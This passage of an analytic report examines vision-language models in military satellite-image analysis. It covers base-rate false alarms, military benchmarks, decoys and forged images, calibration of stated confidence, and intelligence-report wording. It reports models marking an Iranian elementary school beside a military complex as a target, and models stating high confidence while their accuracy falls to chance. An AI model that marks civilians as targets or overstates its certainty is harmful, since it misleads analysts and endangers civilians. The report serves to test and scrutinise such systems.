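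Searching for keywords is a crude way to mark answers, because it would count "No military installation is visible" as a detection but not "an air-defence battery". The civilian pictures may also have been too easy. Most came from around cities, whereas the project focused on missile sites in secluded areas, so a model could do well partly by associating empty terrain with missiles. Pictures of quarries or oil wells in the desert would be a better test. SAMChat's false alarms included industrial facilities and circular fields, which suggests that it depends heavily on geometric shapes.

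### Why most alerts can be false

The paper describes SAMChat's two false alarms in 100 civilian pictures as "98% precision", but this figure is the model's specificity, the share of civilian pictures it correctly doesn't flag. Precision normally means the share of alerts that are correct. When targets are rare, a model with high specificity can still have very low precision.

Suppose a team searches 100,000 tiles that contain 100 real missile sites. Its model has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of the real sites, and a specificity of 95%. It finds 95 sites, but it also flags 5% of the other 99,900 tiles, which makes 4,995 false alarms. Only 95 of its 5,090 alerts are true, or 1.9%. If *p* is the share of tiles that contain a site, the general formula is:

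precision = (p × sensitivity) / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

At the rates SAMChat achieved in testing, the same search would find 81 sites and raise about 2,000 false alarms, so 4% of alerts would be correct. This is a rough estimate, because two false alarms in 100 pictures are consistent with an actual false-alarm rate from about 0.2% to 7%. For half of the alerts to be correct, a model that finds 95 of the sites could flag only about one civilian tile in 1,050. To show with 95% confidence that a model's false-alarm rate is that low, a tester would need to run it on more than 3,000 civilian pictures without a false alarm.

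Narrowing the search area greatly reduces false alarms. If other intelligence cuts the area to 1,000 tiles that still contain all 100 sites, the 95% model raises 45 false alarms instead of 4,995, and 68% of its alerts are correct.

Checking each alert again also helps if the second check is independent of the first. The table shows the results when each check has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity and the team keeps only the tiles that pass every check.

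| Number of checks | Real sites kept | False alarms kept | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 2 | 90 | 250 | 27% |
| 3 | 86 | 12 | 87% |

Each check removes some real sites, and the three together remove 14 of the 100. A team that must not miss a site might accept more false alarms instead.

Two checks are independent here if a civilian tile that the first wrongly flags is no more likely than any other civilian tile to be flagged by the second. Two runs of the same model are rarely independent. If the model mistook a circular field for a launch pad on the first run, it is likely to do so again because the image is the same. Suppose the second run again flags 98% of the real sites and 90% of the false alarms. The team is left with 93 sites and about 4,500 false alarms, so still only 2% of its alerts are true. Repeating a run removes errors caused by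 randomness in the model's choice of words, but not errors caused by the image or by what the model learned in training.

A different model may not provide an independent check. When Danish and colleagues showed 13 models an image with 86 vehicles, all 13 chose one of two wrong answers. An independent check is more likely to come from different evidence, such as a radar image, a series of images from earlier dates or a land register.

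### What a site is for

Models are better at naming a site's type than at inferring its use. The RRS-10K dataset, built mainly at China's National University of Defense Technology, has 10,738 military images from 24 countries, with subjects including launch sites, training grounds, radar stations, ports, barracks and airports. Lai and colleagues tested 43 vision-language models on it, including several from 2026. Most questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The table gives scores in percent.

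| Task | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL-235B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Average of 43 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the type of site | 82 | 71 | 61 | 58 | 50 |
| Name the subtype | 88 | 64 | 41 | 70 | 54 |
| Count objects | 59 | 56 | 59 | 37 | 41 |
| Draw a box around a described object | 0 | 0 | 50 | 26 | 5 |
| Choose civilian, military or dual-use | 87 | 76 | 30 | 50 | 61 |
| Infer the main use | 67 | 49 | 40 | 41 | 29 |
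| Reject objects that are absent | 87 | 96 | 89 | 87 | 83 |
| All tasks | 71 | 70 | 64 | 63 | 52 |

The questions about use concern a facility's main purpose, such as logistics, strikes, reconnaissance or training. Gemini 3 Flash did best with 67%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 40%. The average of 29% is misleadingly low because it includes small document-reading models that scored 2% or 3%. Still, even the best model was wrong about a third of the time when choosing from a list of answers, and analysts usually have no such list.

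Some of the answers marked correct may also go beyond what the images show. Experts wrote descriptions of each kind of target, and the team added material from *Jane's Defence Weekly*, Wikipedia and a fan-made military wiki. GPT-5.4 then drafted the questions, reasoning and answers. If the answer "logistics" came from a reference work and the image shows only sheds and a road, a model that gives this answer gets full marks for reporting more than the image shows.

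Every image in the collection is related to the military, so a model that always answered "military" would probably do very well on the question of whether a site is civilian, military or dual-use. Phi-3-Vision, a small model from 2024, scored 97% on this question, while GPT-5.4 scored 30%. GPT-5.4 might have lost points by calling an airport dual-use, which could be the more careful answer. Adding a few thousand civilian sites that look military would make the test more informative.

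The box scores need similar caution. Qwen3-VL-235B and Gemini 3 Flash scored exactly zero, which would be surprising if they were merely inaccurate. They may have written their coordinates in a format that the scoring did not accept. GPT-5.4 did best, but it had also written the descriptions of the objects to be found. People checked and corrected the boxes, but that would not remove GPT-5.4's advantage in understanding its own phrasing. The results also seem to contain a copying error, because the published score for calculating areas matches the overall average to two decimal places for all five hosted models.

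The high scores for rejecting absent objects are encouraging, since inventing a launcher is one of the worst errors a model can make. But a model can also score well on these questions by answering "no" too readily, which would make it miss objects that are present. One version of Qwen3-VL-32B may have done this, since it got 99% of these questions right but only 52% of a separate set about whether an object was present.

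### The school at Minab

Civilian and military buildings often stand side by side, and a model may treat them as one site. *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), by the American model-evaluation company Vals AI, describes a test in which models had to mark and rank targets in real satellite images. The images showed part of Minab, Iran, where an elementary school stands next to a military complex. Many models marked the school, which an American strike had hit in February 2026.

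The whole study covered 14 models and also used drone scenes. According to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026), the satellite images dated from 2024 and 2025, before the strike, and each condition had 32 trials. On the plain task, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of trials, while GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna never did.

A score of zero does not show that a model recognised the school, because the model may have marked nothing. NEWSru.co.il's *ИИ выбирал мирных жителей, скорые и школу в Иране* (2026) reports that the older Claude Opus 4.5 named a target in only 6% of the satellite trials, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. These figures measure willingness to do the task, and a model that rarely names a target will rarely name a wrong one. Comparing the models' judgment would require knowing how often each marked the school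 in the trials where it marked something.

The Vals AI test shows that a strong current model can repeatedly mark a civilian building as a target when the building is next to a military one. The test covered a single area, so it can't show how often models mark schools as targets in general. Vals AI did not ask the models to decide on strikes, and it says that it did not evaluate targeting accuracy, compliance with the law of armed conflict or performance in real American military workflows.

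Most of the evidence that would have corrected the error was outside the image. Oneindia reported that older satellite pictures showed the school had been separated from the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound about a decade earlier. A single picture from 2024 shows the buildings and walls as they stood that year, but not that one part had changed use. The school also had a website, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. People working from old records can make the same mistake as a model. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) reported that outdated targeting information may have led to the strike.

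The trials also show why repeated runs are a weak check. If each run of Opus 5.5 has a 69% chance of marking the school, a team that runs it three times and accepts the majority answer will mark the school 77% of the time. The vote makes the error more likely because the model is wrong more often than right on this image, so agreement between runs would not be good evidence that the building was military.

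### Camouflage and decoys

Armed forces, unlike the owners of stadiums and ferry terminals, often want analysts to misread their sites. Camouflage causes false negatives by making real objects harder to see. Decoys, such as the inflatable tanks of the Second World War, imitate real objects and cause false positives.

Köksal and Alatan found that SAMChat missed sites where vegetation, low resolution or concealment hid the details. Its score of 81% may also be too high for hidden sites in general, because all the missile sites in the test were on a list made by enthusiasts, so someone had already found them. The test therefore left out sites that nobody outside the military has noticed, which are probably harder for a model to find too.

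RRS-10K includes questions on images with added noise or with random patches masked out. The 43 models averaged 54% on the noisy images and 56% on the masked ones, slightly higher than their average for all tasks. Lai and colleagues conclude that models are highly sensitive to damaged visual evidence, but measuring the harm done by noise or masking would require testing the models on the same questions with clean images. Random patches are also a poor substitute for camouflage, because people usually camouflage the most revealing parts.

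A launcher that covers only 40 by 8 pixels may look exactly like a full-size decoy, and then no model can tell them apart from the image alone. If an airfield has four launchers and twelve such decoys, a model that recognises the shape perfectly will report sixteen launchers, twelve of them false.

If an image shows sixteen objects shaped like launchers but not which of them are real, an honest answer would say so. A vision-language model is more likely to write "sixteen launchers", because captions in its training data name objects and seldom mention that an object might be an imitation. It may then infer from the number that a whole unit has arrived. An object detector can also label decoys as launchers, but it does not go on to infer that a unit has arrived.

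Analysts recognise decoys mainly from evidence that a single picture lacks. Working vehicles move, leave tracks and need fuel and crews, so a launcher that has stood in the same place for months with no sign of activity is suspicious. Infrared images may show whether an engine has been running, and radar responds to material and shape in ways that a photograph does not. Each of these signs can mislead. For example, a real launcher in storage doesn't move. A model that receives only one colour image has none of this evidence, and the weaknesses described earlier in comparing images from different dates would limit its use of a series.

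### Altered and generated images

Unlike a decoy, which is a fake object on the ground, a forgery falsifies the image itself. A forger can add or remove objects in a real satellite image, or use an image generator to produce an entire scene. A genuine image can also deceive if someone labels it with the wrong date or place.

If a forger adds a row of burnt-out aircraft to a picture of an air base, a vision-language model that reports them describes the image honestly but is wrong about the base. The same would be true if the model were given an image tile of the wrong airfield.

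Neither SAMChat's test nor RRS-10K includes decoys or forged images, so a high score on either test is no evidence that a model can recognise them. The models' ability to tell when an object is absent from an image does not help with forgeries, because the object appears in the forged image.

The best protection against faked images is to know where the file came from. An analyst has much less reason to suspect a fake when an image comes directly from the satellite's operator than when it is a screenshot from social media. NPR, for example, used images of Minab from Planet. If the origin is uncertain, the analyst can look for another satellite's picture of the same place from about the same date. Even the free but coarse Sentinel-2 images can show whether a large building is still standing. Comparing a supposedly new picture with archived ones can also reveal that it is old, for instance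 if every parked car is in the same position.

Shadows offer a check within the image itself. On level ground, the length of a shadow depends on the height of the object and the angle of the sun above the horizon:

shadow length = height / tan(sun angle)

With the sun 45 degrees above the horizon, a hangar 12 metres high casts a shadow 12 metres long, or 40 pixels at 30 centimetres per pixel. At 30 degrees, the shadow is about 21 metres, or 69 pixels. If two identical hangars stand side by side and one has a 40-pixel shadow while the other has a 69-pixel shadow, someone may have pasted one of them in from an image taken at a different time of day. Sloping ground can produce a similar difference, so a mismatch justifies further investigation but doesn't prove forgery. Matching shadows are only weak evidence that an image is real, because a careful forger or a good generator may get them right.

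Software can also search for statistical traces that editing programs and image generators leave in the pixels. A classifier trained on the output of one generator may miss that of a newer one, and compressing or resizing a picture can erase the traces. As with missile sites, the share of alerts that are correct depends on the base rate as well as the classifier's advertised accuracy. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine images. If half of the pictures circulating about an attack are fake, 95% of its alerts are correct. If an agency runs the same classifier on images from its regular suppliers, and one in 1,000 is fake, fewer than 2% of its alerts are correct.

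Asking the vision-language model whether a picture is genuine is a poor substitute for these checks. The software may have shrunk the picture and destroyed the traces before the model receives it. The model will usually give a fluent answer anyway, but the analyst cannot know how much weight to give it unless someone has measured how often such answers are right on similar images.

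## How models and intelligence reports express confidence

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, requires their analysts to tell readers how sure they are. Its Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something has happened or will happen. Confidence is how far the analyst trusts the basis for that judgement, which depends on the sources, the logic and the analyst's knowledge of the topic.

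Likelihood and confidence can differ widely. An analyst with two years of daily images may know that a squadron flies on about half of all mornings. The likelihood that it flies tomorrow is then roughly even, but the analyst can have high confidence in that judgement.

For likelihood, the directive ties words to percentage bands.

| Chance | Term | Alternative term |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
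| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Confidence levels such as "high confidence" have no percentages. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a reader of "we have high confidence that an attack is likely" could easily think that "high confidence" makes the attack more likely. Two later technical amendments, on annual training and an ombuds office, did not change the percentage bands.

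The rule grew out of the failure of the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. According to the National Intelligence University, the estimate contained unexplained confidence language. In 2004 Congress required reviews of whether intelligence reports express uncertainty properly. Under the first version of Directive 203, in 2007, analysts had to give their level of confidence and explain its basis.

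Analysts do not always follow the table in practice. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the framework. The former analyst says analysts write "likely" and "unlikely" without consulting the bands, and proposes replacing the seven bands with four. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that many readers of intelligence reports have never had to learn the percentages.

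### Why "85% confident" fits neither slot

A vision-language model's stated confidence justifies a term such as "very likely" only if someone has checked how often the model is right when it gives that number. For example, a model might report two launchers on an airfield's northern apron with 85% confidence, which falls in the band for "very likely". If only 60% of the answers it gives with 85% confidence are correct, the right word is "likely".

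A number that passes this check can still fail somewhere else. Suppose the team checked it on tiles of which half contained launchers. The following formula adjusts it for a place where launchers are rarer:

odds in use = odds in the test × (launcher odds in use / launcher odds in the test)

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so 85% is odds of 5.7 to 1. The 85% becomes 39% if one tile in ten contains launchers, and 0.6% if one in 1,000 does. The formula assumes that tiles with and without launchers look the same in both settings. This is the same problem that makes most alerts false in a search for rare missile sites.

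It is also unclear which claim the 85% covers. "Two launchers stand north of the missile store" makes separate claims about number, type, position and use. If each has an 85% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is 52%.

The number also cannot serve as a confidence level as the directive defines it, because that requires an account of the evidence, including the age and sharpness of the image, the lack of a second source and the possibility of decoys. A model can give 85% for an answer based on a sharp image, a blurred one or, as the tests with missing images showed, no image.

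The former analyst in The Cipher Brief suggests using a text chatbot's estimate to start a debate among analysts. When asked about a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine, ChatGPT gave the estimate "Possible (30–50%)". Using this figure to prompt discussion does little harm, but analysts would need a record of how often ChatGPT's figures for such events had proved right before using it as a likelihood in a report.

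### Three numbers that go by the name of confidence

Token probability is an average of the probabilities that the model assigns to the word fragments in its answer. If four fragments have probabilities of 0.90, 0.60, 0.95 and 0.99, their product is 0.51. Products shrink as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean, here the fourth root of the product, which is 0.84. If the 0.60 belongs to the fragment that chose "launcher" over "truck", the average hides the only uncertainty that matters. Token probability also depends on wording. It is low when the model divides probability between "truck" and "lorry", even though either word would be correct.

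Stated confidence is the certainty the model expresses in words or as a number when asked. The model generates "85%" the same way it generates any other text, so the figure may not match the token probabilities.

Agreement is the share of repeated runs that give the same answer. If eight of ten runs report launchers, agreement is 80%. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) describes refinements that group answers by meaning, so that "truck" and "lorry" count as the same answer, or that vary the input slightly between runs. Ten runs take about ten times as much computing as one. Agreement also measures consistency rather than truth. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school at Minab in 69% of its trials.

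Users of hosted models often have to rely on stated confidence or agreement because they can't get token probabilities. Kim and Moon (2026) tested six hosted models in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, and only GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra returned token probabilities. An object detector gives a score with every box, but a score of 0.91 needs the same checking before anyone reads it as a 91% chance.

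### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin they take the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and then they average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

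calibration error = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

In a set of 100 example answers, 60 have an average confidence of 0.90, and 45 of those (75%) are right. The other 40 have an average confidence of 0.60, and 26 of those (65%) are right. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the answers: 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

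Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, found an extreme case. The model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compressed to run on small machines, and the test was 2,000 questions about everyday photographs. Every answer had a token probability of at least 0.9, and the mean was 0.999, but only 55.6% of the answers were right. With all the answers in one bin, the sum has a single term:

1 × |0.556 − 0.999| = 0.443

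The confidence values are nearly identical, so a threshold can't separate answers a user can keep from those to send to an analyst. A threshold below 0.999 accepts almost every answer, including the 44.4% that are wrong, and a higher one rejects almost every answer. Erol suggests that short answers may be part of the cause, since training can push the probability of a one-word answer close to 1 whether or not it is right.

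The same model had an error of only 0.087 when it captioned photographs. Its confidence was as uniformly high as before, but Erol counted 91% of the captions as correct under a lenient rule that required just one matching word. The error was lower because the test was easier, so it gives no reason to trust the confidence values more.

Confidence scores can have a low calibration error and still be useless. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B had given all 2,000 answers a confidence of 55.6%, which matches its accuracy, its calibration error would have been zero, but a user could not have told good answers from bad ones. Scores can also be useful despite a high calibration error, because small differences between scores within the 0.9 to 1.0 bin can rank the answers well.

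Researchers therefore also use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Teams need a low calibration error to write "likely" or "very likely" and a high AUROC to decide which answers to check first.

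### Can models state their confidence accurately?

In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models how confident they were in their answers to questions about images and video. The table gives results for two of their tests, one of exam-style questions from many subjects and one of mathematics problems with pictures.

| Model | Exam questions: accuracy | Exam questions: calibration error | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: calibration error |
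|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 73.7% | 0.047 | 50.0% | 0.242 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 68.7% | 0.174 | 48.5% | 0.388 |
| OpenAI o1 | 70.4% | 0.245 | 46.7% | 0.474 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 0.321 | 47.9% | 0.485 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.8% | 0.392 | 49.9% | 0.466 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.7% | 0.496 | 45.5% | 0.418 |

Most of the models were badly overconfident. The best two, o3 and o4-mini, can work with images during their reasoning, and Xuan and colleagues credit this for their better calibration. The mathematics results partly support this explanation, because all six models had similar accuracy but o3 had half the calibration error of GPT-4.1. However, o3 also differed from GPT-4.1 in many other ways, and all of these models are now old.

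A model's calibration on text is a poor guide to how far to trust the confidence it states when reading a satellite image. When Xuan and colleagues presented the same problems as pictures and as text, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's calibration error was 0.431 with pictures and 0.200 with text, and GPT-4.1's was 0.216 with pictures and 0.131 with text. Only o3 did better with pictures (0.037 against 0.081).

Training can lower the error a great deal. Xiao and colleagues split the model's output into a description of the image and the reasoning that follows, and had the model state a confidence for each on a scale from 0 to 1. The overall confidence is their harmonic mean:

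overall = 2 × visual × reasoning / (visual + reasoning)

The overall confidence stays closer to the lower value than an ordinary average does. If a model gives 0.4 to its description and 0.9 to its reasoning, its overall confidence is 0.55 rather than 0.65. Reinforcement learning then rewards right answers and subtracts the square of the gap between the overall confidence and the outcome, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.09 at 0.3.

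Nobody had marked the descriptions as right or wrong, so Xiao and colleagues needed a substitute for the correct visual confidence. They hid 80% of each image and measured how much the model's word probabilities changed. A description received a high score if the probabilities changed a lot and the model had also put most of its probability on the words it chose. As in the comparisons with blank images, a large change shows that the model used the image but not that it read the image correctly.

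Training reduced Qwen3-VL-4B's average calibration error from 0.421 to 0.098 on 13 tests, mostly of mathematics and reasoning, compared with 0.167 for the best rival method. Accuracy also rose from 52% to 73%, which alone would bring an overconfident model's accuracy closer to its stated confidence. But the AUROC rose too, from 0.52 to 0.76, so the stated confidence had also become better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the exam questions that Xuan and colleagues also used, the trained model's calibration error was still 0.335.

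### Confidence that ignores the reasoning

In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence depends on the description and reasoning it has already written. They used Qwen3-VL-4B and the version that Xiao and colleagues had trained. They replaced one part of the written output, kept the rest, and compared the probabilities the model gave to each possible confidence score before and after the change. The table shows how often the replacement made almost no difference, as a range over four sets of mathematics questions.

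| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B | After calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Final answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The comparison between columns is inexact because the trained model outputs two confidence scores and the original outputs one. Two versions of a description can also be equally good, and confidence should then stay the same, so Yang and colleagues built pairs in which one version was correct and the other contained an error. Methods with very low calibration error scored near zero on this test or assigned higher confidence to the flawed version.

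The researchers also hid varying amounts of the model's own output from it before it stated its confidence. Confidence fell slightly as they hid more, but rose again when they hid everything. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck" had no consistent effect either, as confidence was no more likely to fall after them than to rise. These phrases appeared in 22.5% of the original model's outputs and 57.2% of the trained model's.

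A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence hardly depends on what it has written. Yang and colleagues suggest that such a model may have learned how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty. That figure is useful on average, but an analyst usually needs to know how likely the model is to be right about a particular tile. A model that is right about launchers 70% of the time and always states 70% gives an accurate long-run figure, but it gives the same figure for a tile on which it has mistaken a fuel truck for a launcher.

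Kim and Moon found that models are poor at predicting their own accuracy on different kinds of task. In November 2026 they published tests of 33 models on 12,855 questions covering tasks such as counting, reading text and searching large images. The models had to predict their accuracy on each kind of task before answering any questions. Of 26 open models, 23 predicted too high, with an average prediction of 84% and an actual average of 72%. Some of the strongest hosted models predicted too low, including Gemini 3.8 Flash by 12 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 18.

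GPT-6.1 Terra predicted an overall score of 86% and scored 87%, but its lowest prediction was for searching high-resolution images, where it scored 94%. When Kim and Moon compared pairs of tasks, the open models' predictions identified the harder task 52% of the time, which is close to chance. The average accuracy of other models identified it 94% of the time. For a buyer, other models' test results are therefore a better guide to which tasks a model will do badly on than the model's own predictions.

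Token probabilities were a better guide to a model's particular weaknesses than its predictions or stated confidence. Kim and Moon had the models answer five questions of each kind and averaged the token probabilities. They then measured how well these averages correlated with the areas where a model was stronger or weaker than its rivals, with 0 meaning no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For the open models, the average correlation was 0.26 for token probabilities, 0.12 for predictions and 0.13 for the confidence stated after answering. For GPT-6 Luna, the correlations were 0.46 for token probabilities and −0.03 for predictions. The correlations for token probabilities are modest, but a user can calculate the averages without knowing any correct answers.

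### Confidence when the image gets worse

Haze, smoke and low sun degrade many overhead images, so it matters whether confidence falls along with accuracy. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added artificial fog to 1,000 everyday photographs, marked one object in each with a red box, and asked five small open models which of four things it was. They controlled the fog with a physical formula:

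share of an object's light that gets through = e^(−3.912 × distance / visibility)

For an object 13.8 metres away, the typical depth of these scenes, 42% of the light gets through when visibility is 62.5 metres and 3% when it is 15.6 metres. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-2B. The last two columns come from separate runs in which the model could choose not to answer. Guessing among the four objects would score 25%.

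| Visibility | Accuracy | Token probability | Stated confidence | Chose "too unclear to decide" | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 99% | 100% | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| 62.5 m | 97% | 99% | 95% | 8% | 1% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 91% | 93% | 44% | 19% |
| 7.8 m | 38% | 82% | 90% | 85% | 53% |
| 3.9 m | 25% | 80% | 90% | 94% | 66% |

The model's accuracy fell to the level of guessing, but its stated confidence fell by only five points. Telling it to give a low number if the image was unclear made no difference, and its stated confidence in the thickest fog still averaged 96%. Qwen3-VL-4B did somewhat better, as its stated confidence dropped to 61%.

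An explicit option to decline worked much better, at least when its wording included the reason. Four of the models chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" more often as their accuracy fell. Qwen3-VL-2B abstained far less often when the option was a plain "I don't know". The fifth model, SmolVLM2, abstained too often to be useful, choosing the longer wording for 96% of the clear photographs.

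The option to decline failed when the question called for yes or no. Fauzan and Surya asked whether the boxed object was, for example, a bus. In the thickest fog, three of the models answered "no" almost every time, even when it was a bus, and almost never declined. Their token probabilities averaged between 92% and 100%. The equivalent error in a site report would be a confident "no launchers" based on an image that shows only haze. It would be safer to ask the model what is visible in a marked area, with an option to call the image too unclear, than to ask whether launchers are present.

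Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared stated confidence with token probability on 100 food photographs, which he blurred, darkened, compressed and damaged in other ways. Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. Its token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones far better. With strong motion blur, the AUROC was 0.96 for token probability and 0.57 for stated confidence. With strong glare, the values were 0.91 and 0.69.

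The most striking contrast in the study, 0.92 against 0.49 on undamaged photographs, is weaker evidence than it looks. The model got 99 of 100 right, so both values depend on where a single wrong answer falls in the ranking. The results for blur and glare are also based on few wrong answers, about seven and thirteen respectively.

Stated confidence and token probability were both unreliable on dark, noisy photographs. When Ferdous reduced the brightness to 15% and added noise, accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but the average stated confidence stayed at 0.87 and the average token probability fell by only 0.06. The AUROC for token probability dropped to 0.62, which is hard to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. Rescaling one signal to fit good photographs cut its calibration error from 0.090 to 0.002 on those photographs, but raised it from 0.650 to 0.756 on the dark ones.

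These were small models, and some larger ones predict the effects of poor images better. Kim and Moon asked models how much accuracy they would lose to blur, noise, compression and hidden areas. The open models' predictions were on average 15 points further from the truth than a simple forecast based on other models' losses. GPT-6.1 Terra's were only 2 points further and Claude Sonnet 5.5's 3. Even so, checking image quality separately before the model receives the picture, as Ferdous recommends, is a more dependable safeguard because it does not rely on the model.

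### Answering only some of the questions

In selective answering, a system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and leaves the other questions to a person. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and the error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold should lower both.

A hypothetical model would get 700 of 1,000 tiles right if it answered for all of them, and its confidence is usually higher when it is right than when it is wrong.

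| Threshold | Tiles answered | Wrong answers | Coverage | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 300 | 100% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 700 | 140 | 70% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 400 | 40 | 40% | 10% |

At the highest threshold, analysts have to examine 600 tiles, including 340 that the model would have got right. If confidence had nothing to do with accuracy, the remaining 400 answers would still contain about 120 errors, and the analysts' extra work would not have lowered the error rate among them. Fauzan and Surya cite 2022 work by Whitehead and colleagues in which real models, when they applied a threshold to their own probabilities, could answer only a small fraction of visual questions at a low error rate.

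A team can also give analysts whole kinds of task, for instance by using the model for land use and leaving all counting to analysts. This requires knowing which kinds the model does worst. Kim and Moon scored the order in which kinds of task would be handed over, with 0 for a random order and 1 for the ideal order. Orders based on the open models' own predictions scored 0.02, while those based on other models' average results scored 0.84. Training three models on their past accuracy raised their average score from 0.10 to 0.59, which is still lower than the score from using other models' published results.

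Avoiding hard cases can lower error rates, but Directive 203 tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. The tiles a model declines will tend to be hazy, crowded or camouflaged, and they may contain the important activity. A person needs to see these tiles, because if the software drops them and the report mentions only what the model found elsewhere, the abstentions become false negatives.

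### From a model's output to a report line

None of these studies uses a dataset of overhead images, so their figures don't show how often a model would be right when it reports 85% confidence about an airfield. The closest evidence comes from a test of counting, in which Kim and Moon found that 22 of 27 open models predicted nearly the same accuracy for pictures with 21 to 50 objects as for pictures with one to three. All 27 lost more accuracy on the crowded pictures than they had predicted. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed much more accurate than the other models when there were many objects. Most models would probably be overconfident when counting containers in a full port.

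A team can measure a model's calibration itself if it has images with known contents from the same sensor and kinds of site as its real work. About 200 answers given with a stated confidence of 85% are enough to estimate their true accuracy to within five percentage points. The result holds only for that model, prompt and mix of sites, so the team would have to repeat the measurement after a change of model, such as Maven's move away from Claude.

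Suppose the model states 85% for its two launchers, and the team's records show that 130 of 200 such answers at similar airfields were right. That is 65%, with a margin of about seven points either way, so the proper word is "likely". The 85% does not belong in the report. The basis for the judgement does, in a sentence of its own, and so does an observation that another analyst could check:

> An optical image taken at 10:40 on 4 December, with 30-centimetre pixels and light haze, shows two vehicles on the northern apron, each about 12 metres long and 2.5 metres wide. They are likely (55–80%) to be missile launchers. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on one image and on a label from a vision-language model that was right in 130 of 200 similar cases. Fuel trucks or decoys of this size would also look much the same. A radar image, or fresh tracks behind the vehicles,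 could change the assessment.

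## How reviewers catch false descriptions and why they miss them

Before a model's description goes into a report, a reviewer should compare it with the image. The reviewer may still accept a reported launcher that isn't in the image, or miss one that the model left out. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, makes both errors more likely.

Sandia National Laboratories, which does research for the US National Nuclear Security Administration, has run a long series of experiments to learn how nuclear inspectors would cope with image software that is sometimes wrong. The experiments imitated an object detector rather than a vision-language model, so the results apply to written descriptions only by analogy.

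### Searching for a letter

Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) used a standard psychology test in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*. Online participants viewed 120 images, each showing ten grey letters on a cloudy background, and said whether each image contained a target, a T with a perfectly centred crossbar. The other letters were lookalikes with the bar off centre, and 60% of the images contained a target. Without help, participants were right 80% of the time and found about 74% of the targets. *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, an earlier conference paper by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, gives the unaided accuracy as 79%.

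In four further experiments, a blue box marked the letter that an algorithm had supposedly identified as the target. The researchers had placed the boxes themselves, which let them control how often the aid was wrong and in what way. It could box a lookalike in an image with no target (a false alarm), leave a real target unboxed (a miss), or box a lookalike when the target was elsewhere. Participants knew that the boxes were not always right.

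Even poor aids helped, because a correct box saves participants a search and they can quickly reject a wrong one. Their average accuracy was 87% with an aid that was right on 50% of the images, 91% with a 70% aid, 96% with a 90% aid and 97% with a 95% aid.

These averages do not show how carefully people checked. With the 95% aid, someone who answered "present" whenever there was a box and "absent" whenever there wasn't would have got 116 of the 120 images right, or 97%, which was also the participants' average. Doing the same with the 50% aid would have scored only 67%, so participants who used that aid must have corrected many of its errors. A team therefore can't tell from a high overall score whether its reviewers are checking a good model's output, and has to look at the cases the model got wrong.

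The table shows how often participants answered correctly in such cases. The first group had a qualification for consistently good online work and saw all three kinds of error. The second group did not need the qualification, and each person saw only one kind of error.

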